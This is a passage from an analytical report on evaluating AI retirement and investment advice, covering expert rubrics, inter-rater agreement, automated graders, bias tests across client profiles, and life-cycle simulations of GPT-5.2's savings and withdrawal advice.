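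Developers should compare the results of the advice with what users would have done later without it. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to start saving $2,000 a year at 25. If she would otherwise never have saved, the advice adds about $242,000 to her savings after 40 years at 5 percent. If she would have started two years later anyway, it adds only about $26,000. The first-year records are identical in both cases. To tell them apart, developers need to follow a randomly chosen comparison group beyond the first year. They should also check that contribution rates really changed, since Choi and colleagues found far fewer increases than earlier opt-out figures had suggested.

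Some AI assistants may change a user's contribution rate themselves as well as give advice. If an assistant tells a user that it will raise her rate to 6 percent in January unless she objects, it has set a default, and her silence is weak evidence that 6 percent suits her. Beshears, Choi and colleagues describe an employer that raised its default from 3 to 6 percent. Under the old default, 24 percent of employees contributed 6 percent of pay, and under the new one, 49 percent did. If developers trained the assistant to propose whatever users leave in place, they would be counting the assistant's influence on users as evidence of what users want.

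Users may also take the default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea found signs that employees saw their company's default investments as advice. An assistant that has just explained a user's finances to her is likely to have at least as much influence.

The people who accept a bad default may be those it harms most. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* studied a plan in which the employer matched only contributions above 12 percent, so 12 percent was probably a poor choice. Employees who stayed at the default earned about a third less than their contribution rate would normally predict.

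An assistant can avoid some of the influence of a default by asking the user to choose. When one large US employer required new employees to choose whether to join its plan, participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher than when employees who did nothing stayed out. If the assistant does propose a default rate, developers can randomly vary it within a range that is reasonable for the user, to measure how much the proposal itself affects what people accept.

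An assistant that stays with a saver when she changes jobs could also carry over her contribution rate, which most workplace pensions cannot do. Auto-escalation usually starts again from the lowest rate at a new employer, and Choi and colleagues suggest keeping the old rate instead. The assistant should first check whether that rate is still sensible given her new pay, employer match and debts.

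## Using expert judgment as the standard

Developers can collect expert judgments much sooner than early measures such as contribution rates and debt, which take at least a year. They can turn these judgments into a test by having several financial planners mark the same AI answers against a written list of criteria.

### Writing cases and criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, is a useful example to follow. The researchers recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law. The finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. For each task, an expert wrote a question of the kind that they or their clients ask, then a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for marking the answer. A second expert reviewed the task.

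Each criterion describes one thing that an answer either does or doesn't do, and has a weight from −10 to 10. Negative weights are for things a good answer should avoid. A grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a woman of 45 with credit card debt asks how much to put into her pension. A planner might mark two answers like this:

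| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the contribution that earns the full employer match | +9 | yes | yes |
| Asks what interest she pays on the card | +7 | no | yes |
| Gives the fund's yearly fee correctly | +4 | yes | yes |
| Recommends putting all her savings into her employer's shares | −10 | no | yes |
| Score | | 13/20 = 0.65 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

Answer B is more complete than answer A, but if she follows it and her employer fails, she could lose her job and her savings at the same time. Yet B scores only 0.15 lower. In a longer rubric whose positive weights total 100 points, the bad recommendation would lower B's score by only 0.10. Developers should therefore fail any answer that makes a mistake this serious, whatever its other merits.

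Independent experts checked the criteria in PRBench and accepted 93.9 percent of them. This suggests the criteria are sensible, although another expert might have written a different list. Only 26 percent of the finance questions are written from a non-expert's point of view, and the sample task is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets in a crisis, so developers of AI retirement advice would need to write their own cases.

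The planners who grade the answers should not know who or what wrote them. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare unlabelled work by AI models and by people in their field. The work could still reveal its source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Narrow criteria help because a planner checking a fund's fee has little opportunity to reward a familiar style.

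### Measuring agreement

Suppose two planners each read the same 100 answers and decide whether the advice suits the client.

| | Planner 2: suitable | Planner 2: unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Planner 1: suitable | 60 | 10 |
| Planner 1: unsuitable | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 percent of the answers, and each calls 70 percent suitable. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

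*κ* = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each planner had called 90 percent of the answers suitable and they still agreed on 80 percent, chance agreement would be 82 percent and kappa would be −0.11. The planners would not have agreed that any answer was unsuitable, but the 80 percent figure alone would not show this.

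When two experts marked answers to 101 PRBench tasks, their kappa was 0.589. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which tests financial reports, found an average of 0.622 among analysts with about ten years of experience. Experts in these studies agreed slightly more than the two planners in the example.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagreed in a similar medical benchmark. They disagreed on 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases, rarely because some were stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question was ambiguous or left out important context, so a retirement case should state the client's debts, job security and other savings. But these flaws explained only about 3 percent of the variation, so better cases won't remove most of the disagreement.

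Physicians disagreed no more often when the medical evidence was uncertain. Experts can evidently agree on how to grade an answer to a question nobody can settle, so a high kappa does not prove that they know what will happen to the patient or the saver.

### Training and testing an automated grader

Expert comparisons in GDPval took more than an hour each on average, which is far too slow for marking the many thousands of answers a model produces in training. Developers can instead have a language model apply the experts' rubric, or train one on the experts' labels. They should then compare its marks with experts' marks on cases it did not see in training.

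Automated graders do quite well on this test. The grader Akyürek and colleagues chose had an average kappa of 0.603 with the two experts, about the same as the experts had with each other. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent between experts. In a small pilot for *Fund2Persona* (2026), automated judges and people preferred the same piece of personalised financial advice in 78.7 percent of pairs. Chance agreement was 50 percent, so kappa was about 0.57. However, only five of the 15 people worked in finance.

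In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between an automated grader's scores and experts' scores rose from 0.204 to 0.627 when the grader had an expert rubric. Part of the gain may come from clearer instructions, because someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the version without a rubric. Replacing the experts who write rubrics is harder than replacing those who grade. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generates rubrics automatically, and its rubrics included 41 to 81 percent of the experts' criteria with the correct values on three benchmarks.

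Developers also need to use the same grader throughout a comparison. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a new grader scored one model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's grader had on one part of HealthBench, but higher on the full set, so no single correction could make the two sets of scores comparable.

Some developers train and evaluate models without experts. Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, trained a small model on about 19,000 personal finance questions, including 3,286 on retirement. Other language models wrote the example answers, chose the best ones, and ranked the finished model's replies. A high score in such a test means that language models ranked the advice highly, without any check by a financial planner.

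### Do planners know what works?

Two planners who share a mistaken belief will agree, and a grader trained on their labels will learn the mistake. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuitions only if their field has regular patterns and they get prompt, clear feedback. A planner who gets a tax rule wrong may find out within a year, but one who tells a 25-year-old to keep 90 percent of her pension in stocks will probably retire before she does, and market luck could hide whether the advice was good.

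Planners see how their older clients are faring, but these are mostly people who could afford a planner and stayed with one. The CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the United States, is running a study that will follow consumers for at least ten years. After the second year, Jurgens (2026) reports in *CFP® Professionals Linked to Stronger Financial Outcomes in Ongoing National Study* that clients of certified planners have greater financial well-being than other people. The board has a stake in this result, and wealth could explain both the well-being and the choice of a planner.

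Advisers' own investments are better evidence of what they believe. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers traded frequently, chased past returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little, for themselves as well as for their clients. After fees, they trailed the market by 3 percent a year, about as much as their clients did. They kept investing this way after they left the industry, so they were not doing it just to convince clients.

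Conflicts of interest matter too. In a 2012 study by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, advisers steered people posing as clients away from index funds and towards actively managed funds with higher fees, according to the summary in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026). An early draft of the Canadian research, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, but that differences in beliefs explained most of the variation in what advisers earned.

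Developers can deal with conflicts of interest by paying planners a flat fee to grade answers that earn them no commission. Neither this nor hiring more planners will correct mistaken beliefs that planners share. Suppose planners recommend an equity share that is 10 percentage points too high on average, and individual recommendations vary around that average with a standard deviation of 12 points. Averaging the recommendations of 16 planners reduces the standard deviation to 12/√16 = 3 points, but the result will still be about 10 points too high.

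It isn't always obvious which beliefs are mistaken. In 2022 the economist James Choi compared the advice in 50 popular personal finance books with economic theory and found frequent conflicts. Popular authors often recommend saving a steady share of pay, while under standard models, many young people should save little until they earn more. Choi attributed some of the popular advice to fallacies, but noted that it is often easy to calculate and allows for limited willpower. A planner who recommends saving 10 percent at every age may misunderstand the theory, or may have learned that clients who intend to start later often fail to do so.

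Asking experts to consider the long-term effects of advice does not provide evidence of its outcomes. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), people with jobs such as teaching and counselling ranked replies to posts about self-discipline. Among 49 of them, human comments that an AI had polished ranked first overall, but polished AI replies ranked first for benefit over the following months. The raters had not seen what happened to anyone who followed the advice, so their ranking of future benefit was a forecast.

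### What planners can check

Planners can check the tax rules, arithmetic and fees in an answer before the client retires. They can also notice when a chatbot has failed to ask an important question or has recommended an unsuitable product. Developers can separate the rubric criteria that planners can check this way from those that depend on later outcomes.

| Criterion | What would settle it | Can a planner verify it now? |
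|---|---|---|
| States the pension tax rules correctly | Current law | Yes |
| Calculates the balance at 65 correctly from the assumed return | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Gives the right fund fee | The fund's documents | Yes |
| Asks about debt, emergency savings and job plans | The conversation | Yes |
| Keeps next year's house deposit out of stocks | The client's needs and the product's risks | Yes |
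| Assumes a realistic return over 30 years | Future markets | No, this is a forecast |
| Recommends the best equity share for someone with an insecure job | Future markets, pay and job losses | No, this is a forecast |
| Recommends the best rate of spending at 70 | Future returns, health and length of life | No, this is a forecast |

Financial benchmarks support this division. The human graders in *FrontierFinance* rarely disagreed about whether numbers were correct, but they disagreed more about whether a financial model would be reliable and easy to check and maintain. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, penalises promises of guaranteed returns, encouragement to take unsuitable risks and invented facts about products. A planner can identify all of these from the conversation, the client's details and the product documents.

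Passing such checks is only a minimum requirement. According to Gies Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026), a follow-up study of ChatGPT's financial advice found that a newer version was better at maths but had the same financial risks.

Developers should split criteria that combine a fact with a forecast. The criterion "Recommends saving 15 percent of pay," for example, depends on a calculation, which a planner can verify, but also on a forecast of returns and on how much weight the client gives to retirement. That weight is part of the target that developers have to choose.

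For forecasts, developers should record the range of planners' opinions instead of choosing one as the correct answer. In GOBankingRates' *I Asked ChatGPT To Plan a $100,000 a Year Retirement*, a planner objected to ChatGPT's use of the 4 percent rule, under which retirees withdraw 4 percent of their savings in the first year and then adjust that amount for inflation. But *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a 4 percent withdrawal rate as in line with traditional planning advice. One expert could therefore write a rubric that penalises an answer another expert would reward. Simulated lifetimes are a better test of such a rule, including where it appears in GPT-5.2's advice. Choukhmane and colleagues compared that advice with the best plan in a life-cycle model rather than with planners' opinions.

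### Advice that depends on one detail

Even a careful planner who grades one answer at a time can miss a problem that appears only across many clients. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models use everything a client tells them. They created profiles of 1,000 imaginary clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, family, investment timeline and risk tolerance. These details varied almost independently, so older clients, for example, were not generally richer. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then invested each client's money in products from a list of 20.

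For each type of investment, Ross and Lo fitted a statistical model that predicted the recommended amount from the client's details. They calculated the share *s*_*j* of the model's predictive weight that came from each detail *j*, and then

concentration = Σ *s*_*j*²

The concentration for GPT-4o's stock recommendations was 0.78, where 0.1 would mean that ten details counted equally and 1 would mean that only one counted. The statistical model explained 88 percent of the variation, so the result is not due to a poor fit. The table shows the share of the weight that came from the client's stated risk tolerance.

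| Model | Stocks, without web search | Stocks, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse". They point out that suitable advice depends on a client's capacity to take risks as well as her willingness. A woman who calls herself an aggressive investor may still need her money in three years. People also tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising.

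High concentration is sometimes reasonable. Whether the client had an education goal accounted for 84 percent of the weight in GPT-4o's recommendations on tax-advantaged accounts, but one of the products was a college savings plan, which is of little use to clients without that goal. Risk tolerance should also strongly influence how much someone holds in stocks. Ross and Lo do not claim to know the right portfolio for each client, but they argue that a good rule should not depend almost entirely on one detail. This criticism applies more to GPT-4o than to the full GPT-5.4, which relied on a wider range of details.

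Human advisers may have a similar weakness. According to Rational Reminder's *Episode 278*, an interview with Linnainmaa, an adviser's own portfolio influences clients' portfolios more than the clients' characteristics do.

Searching the web made the recommended portfolios more diversified, but for all three versions of GPT-5.4 it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. Ross and Lo used two other AI models to compare the explanations given with the advice. These models rated GPT-5.4's reasoning as better suited to the client with web search in 37 percent of comparisons and without it in 3 percent, and the rest were ties. The explanations therefore seemed more personal even though the portfolios had become less so. A rubric that rewards an answer for mentioning the client's circumstances could likewise give a high score to advice that is poorly tailored to the client.

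Developers can detect this by changing one detail about the client at a time and checking how the advice changes. Planners may disagree about how much a client should hold in stocks, but most would agree that she should hold less if she needs the money in three years instead of 30. Planners can therefore check whether the advice moves in the right direction, even when the right amount depends on a forecast.

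### Comparing models on identical clients

Developers can also compare several models' advice for the same client. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose a portfolio with 30, 60 or 90 percent in stocks for each of 1,000 client profiles, five times per client. Each model gave the same answer all five times for 83 to 92 percent of clients, but all three models agreed on only 72.9 percent. GPT and Gemini agreed on 94.2 percent, and Claude usually recommended more stocks when it differed from them.

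If each client has one best portfolio, at least one model was wrong about each of the 271 clients on whom they differed. The models therefore made at least 271 mistakes in 3,000 recommendations, or 9 percent. The comparison can't put an upper limit on the error rate, because all three models may be wrong about the same client. The agreement between GPT and Gemini also doesn't show that Claude is wrong, since those two may have learned the same rule of thumb from similar text.

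The comparison is more useful for finding questions to ask planners. Other things being equal, GPT and Gemini recommended less risk for education savings than for retirement savings, while Claude recommended more. Planners can discuss whether either choice is justified when the client would need the money at the same time in either case.

Some tests do not require an agreed answer. In a University of Georgia study that Peat describes, researchers put the same questions to seven chatbots and changed only the client's race and gender. All seven recommended that every client withdraw 4 percent of savings in retirement. But ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, and Meta AI suggested fewer stocks for women. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggested that a model might assume a minority worker would take longer to find a new job.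 If job security is the reason, the chatbot should ask about it instead of inferring it from race.

Developers can look for such differences without knowing how large an emergency fund should be, but they need to repeat each question many times. Even Gemini, the most consistent of the three models in the larger comparison, gave more than one answer for 8.5 percent of clients when the question was repeated with the same details.

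## Simulating lifetimes under the advice

A planner can't verify whether a client should keep 65 percent of her savings in stocks or withdraw 4 percent a year, because that depends on events over the next few decades. Researchers can simulate those decades instead, as Choukhmane and colleagues did to evaluate GPT-5.2's advice. They used a life-cycle model to draw pay rises, layoffs and investment returns at random and to work out the best possible choices for comparison.

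### Inside a life-cycle model

In their model, everyone starts work at 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90. US mortality tables give the chance of dying each year. A worker's pay follows

ln(pay) = *g* + *η* + *ε*

Here *g* is the typical level at that age, *ε* is a one-year surprise, such as a bonus, and *η* covers longer-lasting changes, such as a promotion. Workers who change jobs usually get a raise. Those who lose their jobs receive benefits worth 40 percent of their earlier pay and earn less when they find work again.

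Savings grow from one year to the next according to

*L*_next = (*L* + *s*) × (1 + 0.79 × *r*)

where *L* is current savings, *s* is the amount added, and *r* is the return, of which tax takes 21 percent. Bonds and cash earn 2 percent a year after inflation. A diversified stock fund earns 8.4 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Savers can also buy shares in individual companies and other risky assets such as crypto and gold. The researchers set the returns on these so that buying them never improves the trade-off between risk and return. Income tax and Social Security follow the US rules for 2025, and nobody can borrow.

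The utility function is a more general version of −1/*c*:

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1−*γ*)

Setting *γ* to 2 gives −1/*c*, and a higher *γ* means stronger aversion to risk. A computer finds the best choices by working backwards from the last possible year of life. At 89, the best plan is to spend everything. Once the computer knows how much well-being each level of savings produces at 89, it can find the best choices at 88, and so on back to 22. Each year it solves

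*V*_*t* = max [*u*(*c*) + *β* × *m*_*t* × E(*V*_*t*+1)]

*V*_*t* is the most well-being a person can expect from year *t* onwards, *m*_*t* is the chance of surviving to the next year, and E averages over the possible jobs, pay and returns. The person chooses how much to spend and how much to hold in stocks. To test a chatbot, the researchers keep the random events and let the chatbot's advice determine these choices.

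### One year of simulated advice

The advice depends on what people ask, so Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 US adults write messages to an AI tool. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed a check for AI-written answers and 15 whose messages were too vague, leaving 952. Only 45 percent of respondents mentioned a dollar amount.

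The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, repeating five steps every year. Their own example is a 26-year-old.

1. The simulation records her situation. She earns $68,810 before tax ($62,223 after) and has $17,938 in bonds and cash and $6,442 in a diversified stock fund.
2. It draws messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status. This one was 25, earned about $75,000 and wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. The simulation replaces the respondent's age, pay and savings with the 26-year-old's, but keeps the rest, including rent of $1,700 a month.
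3. GPT-5.2 replies in at most 200 words. It suggests an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15 to 25 percent of gross pay, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account called "FUN" to be spent.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the reply into amounts by following fixed rules. She will spend $44,378, add $5,400 to bonds and cash, and put $12,445 into stocks.
5. The simulation draws her luck for the year. She keeps her job, her pay rises to $73,016, and her stocks gain about 3 percent, so she has $43,310 at 27.

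The next year she gets another respondent's messages, and GPT-5.2 has no memory of its earlier advice. Someone who lives to 89 receives 68 separate pieces of advice.

The translation in step 4 can introduce errors. The $5,400 is exactly 12 payments of $450, the middle of the range for the fun account. If the figure came from there, GPT-5 Mini recorded money for going out as savings, and she should have spent $49,778. The match could also be a coincidence, since topping up an emergency fund to four and a half months' pay would take $5,396. Choukhmane and colleagues found similar results when they skipped the translation and had GPT-5.2 give amounts directly, so such errors probably don't explain their main findings. A developer should still have people check a sample of translations.

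GPT-5.2's advice varied more between replies to the same messages than between translations of the same reply. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the median standard deviation was $3,220 for recommended yearly spending and 6.5 percentage points for the equity share. When they translated one reply five times, the figures were only $335 and 1.6 points.

### Where the advice improves on what people do

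Over 20 percent of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no stocks, whereas nearly all the simulated savers came to hold a diversified stock fund. Their equity share averaged about 65 percent and fell after age 45. Many also bought crypto, gold or individual shares, but these usually made up only 2 to 3 percent of a holder's wealth.

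Following the advice for just one year would have had much smaller effects. It would have raised the share of respondents who own stocks by 5 to 10 percentage points, and someone starting with no savings could not have built a large emergency fund in that time. The main advantage of simulating a whole life instead of grading one answer is that it captures effects that build up over many years.

The advice also responded sensibly to what people wrote. Messages that mentioned inflation or a possible recession led to saving rates about 4 points higher and slightly fewer stocks. Messages about financial hardship lowered the recommended saving rate by about 10 points.

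### Where it departs from the model

To measure the patience implied by the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues solved their life-cycle model for thousands of combinations of the discount factor *β* and risk aversion *γ*. They looked for the combination that best matched the savings and equity shares of people following the advice. The last column below shows the weight each discount factor puts on well-being 30 years from now, relative to this year.

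| Messages | Model | *β* | *γ* | Weight on 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Survey | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Survey | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Structured | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 4.7 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.2's advice makes sense in the model only if people value a good year at 65 nearly three times as much as a good year at 35, and few people would say they do. Simulated savers still working in their early sixties had $2.15 million on average but spent about $53,400 a year. Withdrawing 4 percent of that wealth would provide about $86,000 a year, even without their pay. A few lucky investors raise the average, but the typical saver also had over $1 million at retirement.

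The advice was at least as cautious after 65. More than 98 percent of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of savings, while almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew so little. GPT-5.2 also often recommended round numbers, and 31 percent of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10 percent.

The advice about job loss is harder to defend. When simulated savers lost their jobs, their income and recommended spending both fell by about half, even if they had plenty of savings. Unemployed people in their early sixties spent about $27,200 a year on average while holding $1.9 million. In the life-cycle model, people draw on their savings after losing a job, so their spending barely falls, which is much of the purpose of an emergency fund.

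GPT-5.2 also let portfolios drift. If a saver has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and stocks rise by 20 percent, her equity share rises to 64 percent, and she would have to sell some stocks to bring it back to 60. GPT-5.2 usually advised people where to put new savings but not whether to rebalance existing ones, so equity shares moved almost one-for-one with the market. An earlier study that Choukhmane and colleagues cite found about half as much drift among real investors.

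### What a better question fixes

The researchers also tried a structured prompt that listed the saver's age, income, job history and account balances, stated the expected returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a financial adviser trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, the implied discount factor fell to 0.990, a plausible value. Spending fell less after job loss, and retirees used more of their savings.

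Part of this improvement may come from one line in the prompt stating that the saver did not care about wealth after death. The survey respondents rarely mentioned leaving money to heirs, but GPT-5.2 may have allowed for it anyway. Developers could test this by rerunning the simulation without that line.

The structured prompt did not fix rebalancing, although it included an explicit question about whether to move money between accounts. Developers therefore can't rely on collecting more information from users, and would have to train the model to rebalance or add a separate check.

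### Gaps between groups

Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time, giving the simulated savers the same pay, layoffs and returns in each run. Any difference between runs therefore comes from the messages and the replies to them.

| Messages written by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions, compared with those who missed none | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in stocks |
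| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Savings 4.3% lower |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in stocks |

To explain the gender gap, the researchers took the 83 percent of respondents whose messages did not reveal their gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

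*Y* = *b*_D × (a woman wrote the message) + *b*_S × (the label said "woman") + controls

where *Y* is the change in the share of wealth in diversified stocks that year. Messages by women lowered it by 0.96 points, whatever the label. The label "woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points for identical messages. So about two-thirds of the 1.5-point gap came from what people wrote, and one-third from how GPT-5.2 responded to their stated gender. The split applies to a single year's investment advice, not to the $60,000 gap in wealth. Labels for race had no detectable effect on the recommended portfolios.

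The part due to the label is harder to justify, since a chatbot can ask about risk tolerance or job security if either is relevant. The part due to the messages is partly legitimate, because women wrote more about debt and safe investments, and good advice should reflect that if it is what they need.

Lower wealth also does not necessarily mean lower well-being. People who had not used AI for financial advice wrote messages that led to less saving, but they may have received better advice as measured by lifetime utility, because the usual advice leads to more saving than a person of ordinary patience would want.

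### What the simulation leaves out

GPT-5.2's reply to the 26-year-old recommended investing through a 401(k) or another tax-advantaged account first. Neither this advice nor a reminder to collect an employer match would improve a chatbot's score in the simulation, because the simulated savers have only an ordinary taxable account and no match.

Debt causes a similar problem. "Debt" was among the most prominent words in the survey messages, but the model has no debt, and GPT-5 Mini had instructions to count debt payments as spending. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to pay $3,000 off a credit card at 20 percent interest. She would save about $600 in interest over the next year, but the simulation treats the $3,000 as spending she has enjoyed and gives her no later benefit. The model also leaves out buying a home and choosing insurance. Choukhmane and colleagues say that other researchers could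 adapt the method to cover such decisions, but until someone does, a good score will be little evidence of how well a chatbot advises on them.

The comparison also assumes that the life-cycle model is right. Under that model, young people should hold very high equity shares, whereas GPT-5.2 has them build up cash first. Choukhmane and colleagues note that economists get lower shares for the young when they add a cost of owning stocks or make pay and stock returns move together. If those features are realistic, GPT-5.2's caution may be a strength. Halving spending after a job loss while holding a large balance is more clearly a mistake, because it would be a poor choice under most versions of the theory.

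### People who don't follow through

The simulated savers follow all of GPT-5.2's recommendations every year for life. Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. They also suggest that GPT-5.2's high saving targets may be defensible because people tend to fall short of their targets, so a target that is too high may lead them to save about the right amount.

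A chatbot can compensate for savers who fall short of its advice by recommending more than they need. If a saver should put away 12 percent of her pay and people save only 60 percent of the amount a chatbot recommends, it should recommend 20 percent. But a saver who follows that advice exactly will spend too little for decades. If half of users comply fully and half save 60 percent of the recommended amount, the average is 16 percent of pay, and only half of them save the right amount. A high target may also lead some people to give up altogether.

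The defence fails for retirement spending. If a recommended withdrawal is already too low, a retiree who withdraws even less ends up further below the right level of spending. There is also no evidence that GPT-5.2's targets are too high by the amount needed to offset people's incomplete follow-through.

Developers can test an allowance for poor follow-through by simulating people who make only part of each recommended change, or who stop following the advice after a market crash. They should base these patterns on records of what users did. If the allowance helps, the chatbot should tell users about it, so that someone who sticks to plans can choose the lower figure without it.

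### The 4 percent rule

GPT-5.2's withdrawal advice resembles the 4 percent rule, under which retirees set their withdrawals in the first year and then adjust them only for inflation. According to Morningstar, an investment research company, the financial planner William Bengen found in 1994 that the rule would never have failed historically.

Because GPT-5.2 has no memory of the first withdrawal, GPT-5 Mini converts "the 4 percent rule" into withdrawing 4 percent of the retiree's current savings each year. Suppose she retires with $1 million and a crash reduces her savings to $700,000. Under Bengen's rule she still withdraws $40,000 in today's money and may eventually run out. In the simulation she withdraws $28,000, so her spending falls but her savings can never run out. The simulation therefore can't show how risky Bengen's rule is.

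Estimates of a safe withdrawal rate depend heavily on the returns that researchers expect. Morningstar uses forecasts to find the highest starting rate that gives savings a 90 percent chance of lasting 30 years. That rate was 3.3 percent in 2021 and 4.0 percent in 2023, according to Morningstar's *The State of Retirement Income* (2024). It is 3.9 percent for 2026, up from 3.7 percent for 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The New Safe Retirement Spending Rate* (2025).

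*The safe withdrawal rate* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and colleagues, 2025) used historical returns from 38 developed countries and found a much lower rate than Morningstar's. A 65-year-old couple who accept a 5 percent chance of running out of money can withdraw only 2.31 percent, or $23,100 a year from $1 million. Part of the gap comes from the stricter limit on risk, and part from the data. A 2022 draft of the paper, summarised by LeCompte for the research site CXO Advisory, estimated that a couple with 60 percent in stocks who followed Bengen's rule would run out 3.5 percent of the time with US returns and 17.4 percent of the time with returns from all 38 countries. A grader that relied on US history would therefore approve of the rule but might reject it if it used the international data.

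### How returns change the best portfolio

Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2024), in *Beyond the Status Quo*, used similar data to question the standard advice to hold bonds and to reduce stocks with age. They simulated a US couple who save 10 percent of their pay from 25 to 65 and then follow Bengen's rule. They drew returns from 39 developed countries between 1890 and 2023, in blocks that averaged ten years. Each block was a run of consecutive months from one country, so that a long slump or a period of high inflation stayed intact.

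They then asked how much a couple using another strategy would have to save to be as well off as a couple who save 10 percent and use the best fixed mix. They based well-being on retirement spending and the money left at death. One alternative is a target-date fund, which moves from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches and is the usual default in US workplace plans.

| Strategy | Saving needed | Average savings at 65 | Chance of running out |
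|---|---|---|---|
| 33% domestic stocks, 67% international stocks | 10.0% | $1.07 million | 7.0% |
| Target-date fund | 16.1% | $0.77 million | 19.7% |
| 100% domestic stocks | 16.3% | $1.02 million | 17.1% |
| 60% domestic stocks, 40% bonds | 19.3% | $0.71 million | 16.9% |
| 100% short-term government bills | 56.2% | $0.27 million | 38.9% |

The best mix contains no bonds. Bonds earned under 1 percent a year after inflation in these data, compared with about 7 percent for international stocks. Bonds also become riskier over long periods, because high inflation can reduce their value for years. Stocks, by contrast, tend to recover some of their losses.

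This result depends on how the researchers model returns. When they let couples add bonds at retirement, the best share varied widely:

| Returns in the simulation | Best share in bonds after 65 |
|---|---|
| Domestic investments, each month drawn separately | 42% |
| Domestic investments, long blocks | 30% |
| Domestic and international investments, long blocks | 3% |

Choukhmane and colleagues' model is closest to the first row, since it has one US stock index and each year's return is independent of the last. Under those assumptions, GPT-5.2 is right to reduce stocks with age. With long blocks and international stocks, the same advice would be a mistake, though perhaps a small one. A couple who move 20 percent of their savings into bonds at retirement would need to save 10.1 percent of their pay instead of 10.0 percent to be equally well off.

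In *Why Not 100% Equities* (2024), Clifford Asness, a cofounder of the investment firm AQR, attacked an earlier draft. He argued that stocks have a higher expected return than bonds, so it is unsurprising that they usually do better over long periods. He said investors should first find the mix with the best return for its risk, then borrow to invest more in it if they want higher returns. He also objected that rising stock prices had inflated past returns, and that investors can't all move into stocks at once without pushing up prices and lowering future returns. AQR sells alternatives to ordinary stock funds, so Asness has a commercial interest in the question, but his objections deserve an answer.

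The later version of the paper addresses borrowing. If couples can borrow at 1.4 percentage points above the government bill rate, the best strategy is to borrow 55 percent of their wealth and still buy only stocks. With the same borrowing, couples using Asness's mix of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds would have to save 24.4 percent of their pay to do as well as a couple saving 10 percent. The best portfolio includes bonds, at 15 percent, only when couples can borrow almost as cheaply as a large institution. This is a good reply to Asness for ordinary savers, most of whom can't borrow in their retirement accounts.

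The objection about past returns is harder to answer, because resampling them can't show whether future returns will be worse. Data from 39 countries reduce the risk of relying on one successful market but don't remove it. The couples also couldn't choose inflation-linked bonds, which would have protected them from inflation, the main danger of holding bonds.

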